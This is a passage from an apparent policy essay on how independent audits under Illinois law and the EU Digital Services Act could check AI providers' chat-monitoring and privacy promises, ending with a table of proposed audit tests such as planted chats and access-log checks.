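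The omission seems to extend beyond one company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. These all concern what a model might do rather than what a company does with people's conversations.

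The arrangement could still be a good template for a privacy audit. An assessor working inside the company could test whether chats are deleted, look for ways to open a chat without leaving a log entry, and watch how reviewers handle a flag. The most useful term to copy is the right to say publicly what the company refused to show. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce has a similar right. The current assessments may also create a small privacy risk. If the training data that assessors can see includes users' chats, more outsiders will be able to read them, so OpenAI should say whether it removes those chats before giving assessors access.

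### Audits that the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that annual audits start in 2028. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

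The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Martin's threat against Paul and a school shooting are both far outside this definition.

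The Illinois law covers chat monitoring only indirectly. Each company must publish a framework describing how it reduces catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for that framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If a framework says that classifiers screen chats for help with biological weapons, the auditor would have reason to check that they do. The law would not require the auditor to check how long the company keeps the chats or who reads them. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a privacy promise, but it usually acts after the harm has occurred, and it has no yearly audit to alert it to violations.

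Some of the law's rules would still suit a privacy audit. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barred the company from tying the auditor's payment to the result. It also gave the auditor access to unredacted documents and required the company to explain the nature of any redactions in the public version.

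European law may require more. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It will have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026) and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

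If OpenAI cites chat monitoring as a measure that reduces risks such as harm to minors, auditors could ask whether it works. They could also ask whether OpenAI has considered the risk that monitoring itself poses to users, because the systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, among which the law names privacy and the protection of personal data. This second question is wider than any in the Illinois law.

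Auditors may not ask that question. The Act's drafters had web search and public posts in mind, not conversations with a chatbot. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. That wording seems broad enough to include Martin's chat, but OpenAI could argue that the duties apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company over the coming months.

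The Act also requires companies to publish reports on how they moderate content, with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. If the Commission treats scanning private chats as content moderation, OpenAI would have to publish error rates for its classifiers in Europe.

### What the companies publish now

The published figures are hard to compare. The table lists figures mentioned earlier from Anthropic's transparency report and research and from OpenAI's statements. A dash means those sources contain no figure.

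| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0.05% of traffic, for one weapons classifier | – |
| Conversations read by people | – | – |
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million, second half of 2025 | – |
| Appeals | 52,000, of which 1,700 succeeded | – |
| Referrals to the police | – | 200 or more, third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI says in its 2025 transparency report that it measures risk partly by how often outputs are flagged, but it gives no totals where it describes its risk metrics. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI also lists "public reports on enforcement actions", again without figures.

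Readers would learn little about how well monitoring works even from complete totals for bans and appeals. In the example of 100 million conversations, a provider could truthfully announce that it had confirmed 810 dangerous conversations in a month without mentioning the 190 it missed or the roughly 1,000 harmless ones its reviewers read. Appeals wouldn't reveal the harmless ones either, because users can't appeal a review they never heard about.

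The most important missing figures are how many conversations people open and what share of those turn out to be harmless. A provider that logs every access could count both without reading any more chats. Providers could also publish an estimate of recall from planted tests, though this would be harder. Totals for police referrals would be more useful with the outcomes, including how many led police to send officers to someone harmless. The police would have to share this information, and the provider should combine small numbers so that nobody could identify a particular person.

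Some secrecy is justified, because publishing recall for every type of request would show attackers where a provider's classifiers are weakest. The provider could instead give those details to an auditor and publish broader figures, such as one for violence and one for fraud. There is little reason to hide how many chats staff opened last year, since that number would not help attackers.

### What an auditor could require

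An auditor could test a provider's main promises. Most of the tests below use planted chats or existing records, so they expose few real conversations.

| Promise | What the auditor could require |
|---|---|
| Monitoring catches serious threats | Planted tests every three months, written by outsiders, with separate results for each kind of harm |
| People read chats only when safety requires it | A published count of the chats that staff opened for safety, and the share they cleared |
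| Staff can't open chats without approval | A match between every access and an approved case, and an attempt to open planted chats by unlogged routes |
| Deleted chats disappear within 30 days | A search for planted phrases in databases, backups and case files, with a list of every exception |
| Opting out keeps chats out of training | Planted chats from opted-out accounts, some of them flagged, and a search for them in the training data |
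| The police hear only about credible threats | A second review of a sample of referrals by an outside expert, who also learns what the police found |
| Staff can't read encrypted chats | A comparison of the running software with the version the auditor inspected, including any emergency override |
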